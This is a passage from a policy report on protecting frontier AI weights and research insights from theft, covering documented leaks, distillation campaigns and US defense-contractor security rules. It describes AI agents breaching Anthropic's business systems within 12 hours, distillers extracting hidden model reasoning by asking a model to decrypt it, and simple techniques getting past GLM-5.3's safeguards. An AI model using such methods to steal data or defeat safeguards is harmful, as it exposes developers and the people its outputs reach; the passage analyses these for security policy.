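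By late May, Anthropic had expanded the program to roughly 200 organizations, about four times the original number, in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

Details of the same model, Mythos, had leaked earlier without any theft, when a security lapse left them in a publicly accessible database. Fortune, the magazine Quiroz-Gutierrez writes for, then revealed that the model existed.

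### Break-ins at the developers

Hackers have also broken into developers' own systems. In early 2023, one got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

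A break-in at Anthropic came to light in October 2026. The start-up Cathedral carried it out under Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and messages between employees.

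Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights, that its own monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the damage, but Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber operations, would have a strong reason to boast of reaching the weights, and TechRadar reports no such claim.

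In both break-ins, the intruders got into places where employees talk but apparently not where the company stores its models. That is reassuring for weights but much less so for algorithmic insights, which researchers discuss in messages and meetings.

### How many leaks went through outside organizations?

The table classifies each case by its main route. The last column shows whether the leak depended on an organization other than the AI developer.

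| Case | What got out | Route | Time taken | Outside organization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Approved recipient | About a week after release | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | Approved customer's employee | Unknown | Yes |
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and supercomputer designs | Insider | About 11 months | No |
| Scale AI, 2025 (alleged) | Customer strategies | Insider at a vendor | Unknown | Yes |
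| Mercor, 2026 | Source code and personal data; perhaps training methods | Intruder at a vendor | Malicious code available for 40 minutes | Yes |
| Mythos access, 2026 | Use of the model | Vendor's environment | Same day | Yes |
| Mythos details, 2026 | Information about an unreleased model | Developer's mistake | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Employees' technical discussions | Intruder | Unknown | No |
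| Anthropic business systems, 2026 | Staff and customer records | Intruder, through vendors' software | Under 12 hours | Yes |

Six of the nine cases, or two-thirds, depended on an outside organization. Without the disputed lawsuit, the accidental exposure and the security test, the share is the same, four of six. But if the Cathedral break-in is treated as a failure of Anthropic's own security, the count falls to five of nine.

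Two-thirds is probably an overestimate of the share of all AI leaks that come through outsiders. Those leaks are easier to notice because, for example, someone posts the weights on a public website or a breached vendor has to answer to several clients. An employee who copies files for a competitor tries to leave no trace, and the employer may prefer to deal with the matter quietly.

The share also doesn't measure how risky each outside organization is. Developers work with many customers, cloud companies and suppliers that have never had a known leak, and nobody has published a count of them. Without that count, the cases can't give a value for q, the yearly chance of a break-in at one organization.

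The kind of secret that escaped depended heavily on what the outsider held. Recipients of Meta's and Mistral's models had complete weights, and those leaked. Mercor had information about clients' training data, which is closer to what a performer in divided work would hold, and several developers could have lost partial insights at once. In the Mythos case, outsiders gained the use of a model that stayed with its developer. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the choice between parallel projects, divided work and shared access limits the damage any one performer can do.

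### Thefts that nobody has made public

No court has found that a state was behind any of the nine cases, but some people inside the industry believe that states have taken a great deal. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that insiders they interviewed between 2022 and early 2024, for an earlier investigation, told them foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They conclude that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer.

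Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. For their 2025 study they interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former operators of state hacking campaigns. That is a wider range of sources than any newspaper account of a single breach has used. But the study doesn't name any stolen model or date any theft, and some passages are redacted, so outsiders can't check the claim.

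A researcher told the Harrises of a running joke that his laboratory was the leading Chinese AI lab, because "probably" all of its work was being spied on. The joke is evidence that employees distrusted their own security, and they may have had good reason, but not that anyone saw a theft. The Harrises also argue for a government role in securing AI research, and their findings support that position.

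The Harrises' public evidence is firmer but proves less. They point to Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, to Ding's thefts, and to a state-backed group that obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read sensitive data on cloud servers. These cases show that Chinese groups want such information and can sometimes get into very well-defended companies, but none involved the weights of a frontier model. They add that most leading American developers had improved their security somewhat since the earlier investigation, though not enough to keep ahead of China.

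A state that stole model weights would hide the theft, and a developer that discovered it might keep quiet too, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach. The public record could therefore look much as it does now whether foreign intelligence services had stolen no frontier weights or several sets.

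## What does a leak give the one who gets it?

A thief who steals a model's weights gets a working model at once. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model, because a thief can apply them to one generation of models after another. They extended RAND's study of weights to insights with the help of 20 experts.

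One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model he trained afterward, though the theft would not have given him a working model.

A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow a training recipe could still sell it to someone better equipped. Techniques for improving a model after its main training are inexpensive, so even a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download.

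Partial information is less useful, but it can spare a rival a lot of trial and error. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A recipe for choosing and cleaning training data, or test results showing which designs failed, would let a rival skip some of those experiments. Test results that describe how testers got around a model's safeguards could also help someone with no AI program.

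### How quickly stolen secrets lose value

Leaked weights lose value as other models catch up, until anyone can download a model just as good. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in capability was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

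Four months is probably too low. Epoch counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better with 95 percent confidence. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the difference.

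In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, but only a model nearly seven months older in simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long planning. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

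Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 probably led open-weight models in hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Insights have no such time limit. An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or when others discover it independently, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can take weeks or years. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates from 2017. Test results probably lose their value fastest, since most describe one model.

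The best available measure of the average value of insights is how much they reduce the computing power, or compute, needed for training. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The pace may have changed since then.

### What a near rival and a distant rival would gain

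At the eight-month halving rate, a model that costs the leader $100 million in compute would cost about $141 million for a rival whose methods are four months behind, and $800 million for one whose methods are two years, or three halvings, behind. Stealing everything the leader knew would save the first rival $41 million on that model and the second $700 million.

Even so, the distant rival wouldn't catch up, because the leader also uses more compute every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. A rival two years behind in both methods and compute therefore trails by a factor of 8 from methods and 25 from compute, or 200 in all. Stealing the insights would remove the factor of 8, but the remaining factor of 25 equals almost 15 months of progress in methods and compute combined. By the same arithmetic, a rival four months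 behind in both would still be about two and a half months behind after the theft. A country that is short of chips but strong in research would gain less than either rival, because its methods may already be close to the leader's.

The distance matters much less for weights. Both rivals can already download an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier, so stolen weights would advance the models either rival can use by about four months, or by six to eight months on the stricter estimates. The table shows the gains from a complete theft, using Epoch's four months and the eight-month halving rate.

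| What leaks | What the thief needs | Rival four months behind | Rival two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | About four months' advance | About four months' advance, or two years' if nobody publishes strong open models |
| Insights | Chips, data and engineers to train a model | Same result with 71% of the compute | Same result with one-eighth of the compute |
| Data recipes and test results | An active research program | Fewer experiments | Possibly many fewer experiments |

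A rival that is far behind has the most to gain from stolen insights but is the least likely to have the chips and engineers to use them. A rival that is close behind can use them immediately but gains little from any one theft, so it has more reason to keep stealing.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even without a leak, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). An outsider can distill a developer's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training on the replies.

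In that February statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 850 each. Every request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which Anthropic says Alibaba used to train its own Qwen models.

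A model's reasoning is valuable because it records how the model worked through a problem, so developers try to hide it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July to obtain this hidden reasoning. One method was to take the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, but said they did not necessarily succeed. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, which had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

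In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said the companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of this shows how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse. On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,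 but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the story relies largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms it.

If distillation does explain much of why open models stay so close to the frontier, better defenses against it will lengthen the lag, and stolen weights will keep their value for longer.

Distillation matters most for shared access, because a rival could hide its requests among those of real researchers. A government could limit how many requests each performer makes, but some research involves running a model millions of times.

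### A rival state or thousands of small actors

A rival state that steals a model gains ground on the country that built it. If the same capability reaches thousands of criminals and amateurs, the harm falls on whoever they attack, regardless of which country is ahead in AI. A state has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, but one person can give it to everybody by posting the weights online, as happened with LLaMA. AISI notes that once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards.

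The best evidence on wide proliferation concerns hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, can build complete working exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 was released about five months after Mythos, and anyone can download its weights. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the study's simulated tests. Anthropic published the study and sells competing models. But Epoch AI, which sells no competing models, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

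What one rival gains from a leak can spread to everyone else. Anthropic says that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) tried to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the attempt worked, one company's copying helped make a hacking tool available to anyone who wanted it.

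Some people think open models help defenders at least as much as attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

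Spreading the work among performers affects these two risks differently. Suppose a hostile intelligence service has a 50 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one performer, and a criminal group has a 1 percent chance. These are the chances that each succeeds at least once.

| | One performer, one year | Five performers, one year | One performer, five years | Five performers, five years |
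|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | 50% | 97% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| Criminal group | 1% | 5% | 5% | 22% |

The service would probably steal from even a single performer within five years, so distribution mostly makes that theft happen sooner. Theft by the criminal group would be unlikely with a single performer, but distribution makes it fairly likely. If a single project were secure enough to keep the service out too, distribution would greatly increase the risk of theft by both.

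These numbers apply to parallel projects, where every performer holds full weights. In divided work, an intelligence service can collect fragments from several performers and, unlike the usual criminal gang, has the staff to put them together. With shared access, small actors may get to use the model for a while, as the Discord group did with Mythos, but its developer can cut them off.

### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

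Chessen and Martell expect AGI knowledge to spread whatever the government does, and a four-month lag seems to support them. Secrecy is also burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication to protect insights from the most capable states. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

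Suppose such rules slowed the leader's research by a quarter. The leader would lose three months of progress every year, and a rival moving at a steady pace would erase a four-month lead in 16 months. Secrecy preserves the lead only if ending the leaks slows the rival at least as much as the rules slow the leader. A rival that gets most of its progress from its own research wouldn't slow down much.

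The usual reply is that a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI systems took over so much research that the compute needed for a given result halved every two months instead of every eight. A four-month lead in methods would then cut that compute to a quarter of its original level, compared with 71 percent at the historical rate. Stolen weights would also be worth more, because the thief could use the model to do the work of many researchers. Early signs of this include Anthropic's claim, reported by Infobae, that Alibaba used Claude to build its training infrastructure and do research on model architecture.

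Acceleration would also make stolen secrets lose their value faster. A thief who took everything once would be a factor of four behind again within four months, so an insider who stayed in place would be far more valuable than any single theft. It's uncertain whether AI research will speed up that much. If it doesn't, the case for strict secrecy around insights is weak, at least against a rival that is only a few months behind.

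The case for protecting weights is stronger, because a head start of a few months can help defenders even if AI research never speeds up. Fasano and colleagues say that the organizations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. A leak of the weights in April would have given attackers the same tool while defenders were still looking for flaws. But the head start protects people only if software makers fix the flaws and users install the updates in time. The Firefox exploits worked because the fixes hadn't reached users.

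## Can thousands of contractors be held to one security standard?

For about ten years the US Defense Department has been trying to get its contractors to protect its information to a common standard. It buys from about 200,000 private companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Many of these companies keep sensitive files on their own computers, where foreign states try to steal them. Since 2020 the department has also been building a program to check whether companies follow its rules, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). No AI program is likely to have nearly as many performers, but it would face many of the same problems.

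### What contractors have to protect

Most of the information at stake is unclassified. The main category is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. This is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. An engineering drawing of a missile part is a typical example.

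Since 2016 the department has required contractors that hold CUI to meet the 110 security requirements in SP 800-171, a publication of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of these requirements are ordinary good practice, such as limiting who can log in, asking for a second proof of identity besides a password, encrypting files and logging activity. Each contractor must also write a system security plan that describes its network and explains how it meets the requirements. Companies that hold only federal contract information, meaning nonpublic but less sensitive details of a contract, must meet 15 requirements.

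The duty passes down the supply chain through each subcontract, which the industry calls flow-down. Suppose a prime contractor, which deals directly with the department, sends a drawing to a machine shop, and the shop sends it to a firm that hardens metal by heating it. The prime must put the security clause in the shop's subcontract, and the shop must put it in the heat-treater's. All three must then meet the same 110 requirements, although only the prime has a contract with the department.

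MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 why this is hard to avoid. Customers often tell her to share only what a supplier needs, but nobody can split up an engineering drawing without losing details needed to make the part. A heat-treater that can't afford the required security therefore can't do the work.

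Protection starts with the government office that decides which files are CUI, and that office often decides badly. Giddens said that officials mark too much. Witnesses at the hearing also said that inconsistent marking can lead companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. In September the Pentagon's chief information office acknowledged industry complaints that its marking was "inconsistent", according to DefenseScoop. Training may be part of the problem. By September 2025, only 267 members of the department's acquisition workforce had completed its introductory course on CMMC, while the program's managers thought it would help if about 113,000 did so within a year of the program's start.

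### A theft of unclassified files

In the best-known theft from a contractor, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island in January and February 2018. The Washington Post revealed the break-in that June, citing unnamed American officials. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, including material on Sea Dragon, a secretive project to combine an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform. They also took sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems, and a Navy unit's library on electronic warfare.

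All of it was on the contractor's unclassified network. The officials told the Post that the material was highly sensitive and that, taken together, it could be considered classified. Under American secrecy rules, an agency can classify a compilation even when each item in it is unclassified. But a contractor that receives files one at a time may not notice when the collection has become secret.

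Frontier AI has the same problem. A rival would learn little from one training log, and a performer would have no obvious reason to lock it away. But a few thousand logs, along with notes on which runs failed, could amount to a training recipe. A program that assesses files one at a time would probably rate every log as harmless.

GAO cites a 2022 federal advisory about hackers who stole sensitive information from a defense contractor. The advisory concluded that several hacking groups had probably been inside the company's network, and that some had been there for a long time.

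### Why the department stopped taking contractors' word

At first, the department relied on self-attestation. A company that signed a contract with the security clause promised to meet the requirements, and usually nobody checked. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some failings were basic, such as weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. The auditors hadn't chosen the companies at random, so their findings don't give a compliance rate for the whole industry.

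A recent settlement suggests how long such failings can last. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government while knowing that they didn't meet its security requirements. The allegations, summarized in Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), cover January 2018 to October 2024. The government alleged that for much of that time the companies had no proper system security plans, that the assessments they submitted were inaccurate, and that they kept engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal standards.

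These are allegations, and the government didn't identify any theft. But if they are accurate, the companies gave false assurances for nearly seven years while working for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA.

The case also shows the main weakness of self-attestation. A company may lose a contract now if it admits to a security gap, but hiding the gap risks a lawsuit only years later, if anyone finds out. The Justice Department sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The law makes lying more expensive, but a lawsuit can't undo the theft of files.

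GAO's 2026 audit doesn't measure how many companies comply either, because it assessed the department's planning rather than the contractors' networks. So the department has applied its standard for a decade without a public, representative measure of how many companies meet it.

### What certification was meant to change

CMMC was meant to make companies prove that they met existing security requirements before they won a contract. It added hardly any new requirements. The department announced a first version in 2020, simplified it in 2021 after companies complained about cost and complexity, and issued the final program rule in October 2024. CMMC has three levels, and the official in charge of each purchase decides which one a contract needs.

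| | Information held | Requirements | Who was to check | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year | In force |
| Level 2 | CUI | 110 | An approved outside assessor every three years if the CUI is defense-related, otherwise the company itself | Self-assessment only |
| Level 3 | CUI tied to critical programs | 110 plus 24 | A Defense Department team every three years | Suspended |

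The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a second NIST publication on defending against "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled groups, often working for states, that stay hidden in a network for a long time. The Defense Department's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center assesses Level 3 and also inspects the private assessors before they can certify anyone.

Companies at every level also have to affirm each year that they still comply. A company that assesses itself at Level 2 can leave some requirements unfinished if it fixes the gaps within 180 days.

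The department planned to phase the program in over three years. Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due a year later, and government assessments for Level 3 in November 2027.

### The suspension

The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, attributed the decision to a shortage of assessors, with only about 100 available for more than 100,000 companies that needed an outside assessment, and to the later phases' potential cost to small and medium-sized companies of more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

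There were too few assessors. In December 2025, according to GAO, there were 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead. If 100,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, and each assessment needed one lead assessor, every lead would have to finish about 115 a year, or nearly one every two working days.

However, Davies's comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. A company needed the certificate only when it won a contract that required one, so the 100,000 wouldn't all have needed it in November. Four months earlier, GAO had warned about the shortage of assessors and found that the department had no documented plan for dealing with one. Officials told GAO that such factors were outside their control and that they could waive assessments where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of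 the program.

On September 3 the department made the suspension binding on its contracting officers, who must now remove requirements for outside assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The instructions cover both government and private assessments, according to a law firm's note to clients, Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, says that companies must still meet the 110 requirements and that it will carry out "select government-led assessments". But its contracts can require only self-assessment, so the department is again relying on most contractors to report their own compliance accurately.

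CMMC's future is undecided. When the department announced the suspension, officials did not rule out canceling the program. A task force had 60 days to review it and by late October had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Davies said in September that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses from industry and others favored a pause and some reform.

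Davies also argued that compliance is a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". That's fair, since a company can pass an assessment and be careless the following month. But self-assessment has the same weakness, and it also gives the company a reason to grade itself generously. The Cyber AB, the private body that approves assessors, has defended the program's use of private assessors, but its own role depends on them.

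Many companies are carrying on despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey last summer by Redspin, in which 78.2 percent of respondents said they were still working toward certification or already had it, and 21.9 percent said they had delayed or slowed down. Redspin sells CMMC services, so the companies that answered were probably more committed than most. About 77 percent of subcontractors said they had heard nothing about the pause from their prime contractor. If so, a change of policy can take a long time to reach the bottom of the supply chain, and a warning about a new threat might too.

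### Does the cost drive out small companies?

The strongest argument for the suspension was that the rules would push small companies out of defense work. Estimates of the cost vary enormously:

- In 2021 the department put the price of an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.
- The Small Business Administration estimates $593,800 per certification for a small company that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.
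- Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the House subcommittee that he had received a quote of just under $200,000. This covered preparation, the outside assessment and any repairs needed to pass.

The department's figures cover only the assessment, while Lattie's quote also covers the work needed to pass. The same difference in scope probably explains most of the gap between the department's figures and the Small Business Administration's. A company that had met the 110 requirements since 2016 would have little left to pay for except the assessment, so estimates of several hundred thousand dollars suggest that many companies haven't done what their contracts already required. In that case, much of the expense is for security rather than red tape, and canceling the assessments would save money mainly because companies would go on without that security.

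The estimates are also hard to reconcile. An annual cost of $7 billion across 100,000 companies is $70,000 each, or $210,000 over a three-year certificate, close to Lattie's quote. The Small Business Administration's figure would put the annual total at nearly $20 billion.

Even so, the objection has some merit. Small companies do specialized work that the department can't easily replace, and GAO also lists their possible departure as a risk to the program. None of the estimates shows how many have left or would leave. Departures would also help secrecy somewhat, because fewer networks would hold the drawings.

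Lattie wanted the government to keep the standard and apply it to less information. He said the department's task force had also found that clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He and another witness proposed secure online workspaces, where a supplier could use sensitive files without storing them. Giddens thought this would help, although a machine shop would still need some drawings on paper. AI research is better suited to these workspaces, because researchers already do nearly all of it on computers.

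### How the classified side differs

The government uses a different method for the roughly 10,000 companies that handle classified information, about one for every 20 companies in the wider defense industry. A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular contract that requires access to such information.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then investigates who owns and controls the company, looking especially for foreign influence, and clears its senior managers. The company must appoint a security officer and run a program to detect insider threats. Employees who will see classified material go through background investigations, followed by continuous checks of records such as arrests and debts. The agency must authorize a computer system before the company can use it for classified work,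 and inspectors return later.

The two systems differ mainly in timing and in what they examine. A cleared company gets access only after the government has approved it. Under self-attestation, a contractor can hold CUI for years before the government looks at its network. SP 800-171 also concentrates on computers. It requires companies to screen people before giving them access but mostly lets the companies decide how thoroughly, whereas the classified system requires each person to be investigated to a government standard.

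Clearance doesn't prevent all leaks. Snowden was a cleared contractor when he took the National Security Agency's files, and more than half of the recent offenders in Herbig's data held clearances. But the Sea Dragon files would have been much harder for outsiders to steal remotely if they had been on a classified network, which has no ordinary connection to the internet.

The classified system is also slow and poorly suited to companies that sell the same product to the public. On October 27, 2026, the Pentagon ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud companies could work on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. One option is a common authorization, so that a company approved by one part of the department wouldn't need separate approval from the others. This would make it cheaper to bring in more performers,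 but a mistake in one approval would affect everyone who relied on it.

### What this means for frontier AI

These rules wouldn't cover the most important secret in AI, the weights of models that companies train with their own money. CUI excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was created for it, so these weights aren't CUI, however dangerous the model may be. The security clauses also don't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include access to a commercial AI model. To protect weights, a program would have to write that duty into its own contracts.

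It would also need a stricter standard than most defense contractors meet. RAND's benchmark for SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, includes SP 800-171 and also draws on CMMC Level 3. RAND adds measures designed for weights, such as keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that fewer than 1 percent of companies would need Level 3, so nearly all the rest would fall short of SL3 even if they met every requirement that applied to them. While the suspension lasts, a performer can't cite a current Level 3 contract requirement as proof that it is ready.

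RAND also expects less from these controls than NIST does. NIST wrote the enhanced requirements to counter advanced persistent threats, which include state hacking groups. In RAND's framework, protection against the ordinary operations of state intelligence services begins at SL4. A CMMC Level 3 certificate would therefore be a minimum for a performer that holds frontier weights, and probably far from enough if China wanted to steal them.

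Another problem is that CMMC still uses the second revision of SP 800-171, from 2020, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Officials told GAO that updating the training and examinations alone could take up to a year once the new rules are final. AI agents can now break into well-defended companies in hours, as Cathedral did at Anthropic, so a standard that takes years to change and a certificate that lasts three years may both be out of date for much of the time they are in force.

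But a shortage of assessors needn't stop an AI program. The Genesis Mission has 342 institutions, fewer than four for each of the 92 approved assessment organizations. If only a handful of them held weights, government teams could inspect those directly and repeatedly, which the Defense Department can't do with 100,000 companies. A parallel program with five well-inspected performers is a reasonable prospect, but it is much less plausible that hundreds could all reach SL3, when the Defense Department can't say how many of its contractors meet a lower standard.

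The cost matters far more for small performers than for large ones. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification would cost less than 1 percent of the figure RAND's source gives for training GPT-4, so a company that can afford to build a frontier model can easily afford Level 2. But the same sum would equal 79 to 119 percent of a first-phase Genesis award. Even if a small team could assess itself, the estimated cost would be more than half of the award. Universities have also objected to these rules.

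A program with many small awards therefore can't protect all its performers to the same standard unless it spends about as much on security as on research. It can instead pay for strong protection at a few performers that hold weights or valuable methods, and give the others work that would do little harm if it leaked. That works only if officials can tell the two kinds of work apart at the start, which the Defense Department has found hard even with engineering drawings.

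## Can universities take part in sensitive AI work?

Universities lead about 60 percent of the Genesis Mission's projects, but they are the performers least used to keeping secrets. Their researchers build careers by publishing, and many of their doctoral students are foreign citizens. Under American rules, the government mostly does not restrict research results as long as researchers are free to publish them and to choose who works on the research. A university that accepts limits on either freedom can do more sensitive work, but may then have to control who sees it.

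### The fundamental research exclusion

The bargain dates from the Cold War, when the government worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American science. Officials used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several scientific societies protested, as Physics Today recounted.

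The Reagan administration responded on September 21, 1985, with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Industrial development and production fall outside the definition. If national security requires an agency to control the results of fundamental research it funds, the agency must classify them. Otherwise it may not restrict how researchers do or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

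The directive therefore treats research as either open or secret, with little in between. An agency must decide before making an award whether to classify the work, and keep reviewing the award afterward. Physics Today called these reviews a loophole because they let an agency classify research that began as unclassified. The exception for restrictions set by statute is a wider loophole, because export controls also rest on statutes.

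The export rules have their own version of the exclusion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial technology that could also have military uses. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology and software from that research if the researchers intend to publish and "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

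Researchers can therefore lose the exemption by agreeing to certain restrictions, even if the government never classifies anything.

| What the researchers agree to | Are the results still exempt? |
|---|---|
| A patent review that delays publication only temporarily | Yes |
| A sponsor's check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied | Yes |
| Internal review of papers by scientists at a federal agency or federally funded research center | Yes |
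| A voluntary government review | Yes, if they release the results in line with the review |
| A government right to refuse publication | Not until the government gives permission |
| A ban on non-citizens joining the team or seeing results early | Not until the ban no longer applies and they are free to publish |
| A general reminder that export laws exist | Yes |

Most national laboratories are federally funded research centers, so their scientists can go through internal review and still do fundamental research. Like everyone else, they lose the exemption if they accept a sponsor's limits. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that a project doesn't qualify if a sponsor must approve publications or the team has accepted citizenship rules.

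The exclusion has an awkward side effect for AI safety. If a team withholds a method it finds dangerous, the method becomes subject to the export rules, though publishing it would have kept it exempt.

### When showing technology counts as exporting it

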